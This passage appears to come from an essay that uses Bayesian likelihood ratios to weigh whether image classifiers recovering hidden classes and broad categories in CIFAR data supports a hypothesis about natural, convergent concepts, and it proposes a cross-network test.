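The best evidence for $N$ from these classifiers is structure that the labels don't contain, such as the hidden classes that Yang and colleagues recovered and the broad categories that Malashin and colleagues' networks learned first. This structure must have come from the photographs or from how the network processes them.

Suppose that recovering the hidden classes has a probability of 0.8 if $N$ is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, and a probability of 0.5 for $N$ rises to

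$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.4\times0.5}=0.67.$$

The 0.8 is below 1 because a trained network might not keep even natural classes separate. Yang and colleagues' VGG network, for example, did not separate them at any stage. The 0.4 is well above zero because simple properties could separate the hidden classes too. Brightness, for example, might separate aeroplanes from dogs because aeroplanes appear against the sky more often. A network can represent brightness before it has learned anything, as the untrained networks in Reizinger and colleagues' experiment show.

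The result depends heavily on how far such properties could explain the separation. If they would explain it in most cases, the probability under the alternative might be 0.7. The table compares the three examples, all of which start from a probability of 0.5.

| Observation | Probability if $N$ is true | Probability if $N$ is false | Probability of $N$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class means form a simplex | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
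| The network separates hidden classes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| The same, if simple image properties usually suffice | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Malashin and colleagues' comparison with random categories does not rule out simple visual resemblance either, since related animals often have similar colours and backgrounds. A supporter of $N$ could answer that these resemblances are also facts about the world. But not just any regularity in the pictures supports the hypothesis, because a network that recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them would not have learned what people mean by an aeroplane.

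Yang and colleagues' DenseNet also separated the hidden classes, but it was trained on the same photographs with the same merged labels as the ResNet, so a simple property that helped one network could have helped the other. Two independent results, each with a ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 4 and raise the probability of $N$ from 0.5 to 0.8. Because these two results may share a cause, their combined ratio is probably much closer to 2 than to 4.

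With the official superclasses of CIFAR-100, however, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, although people tell them apart easily. These failures do not refute $N$, because training might not have required a network to learn those distinctions. But anyone who counts dogs and aeroplanes as a success has to count these failures too when choosing the 0.8.

Most of these experiments also compare a network's groups with human categories rather than with the groups other networks form. Matching human categories is relevant to the claim that natural summaries are the concepts people use, but convergence requires different learners to agree with one another. A better test would compare two networks trained on different pairings of the ten classes, because their labels would give them no common reason to separate the same hidden classes. If they still represented new photographs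 similarly within each original class, the remaining explanations would be the photographs and the networks' common design. Replacing one network with a very different kind of learner would help separate these two explanations.
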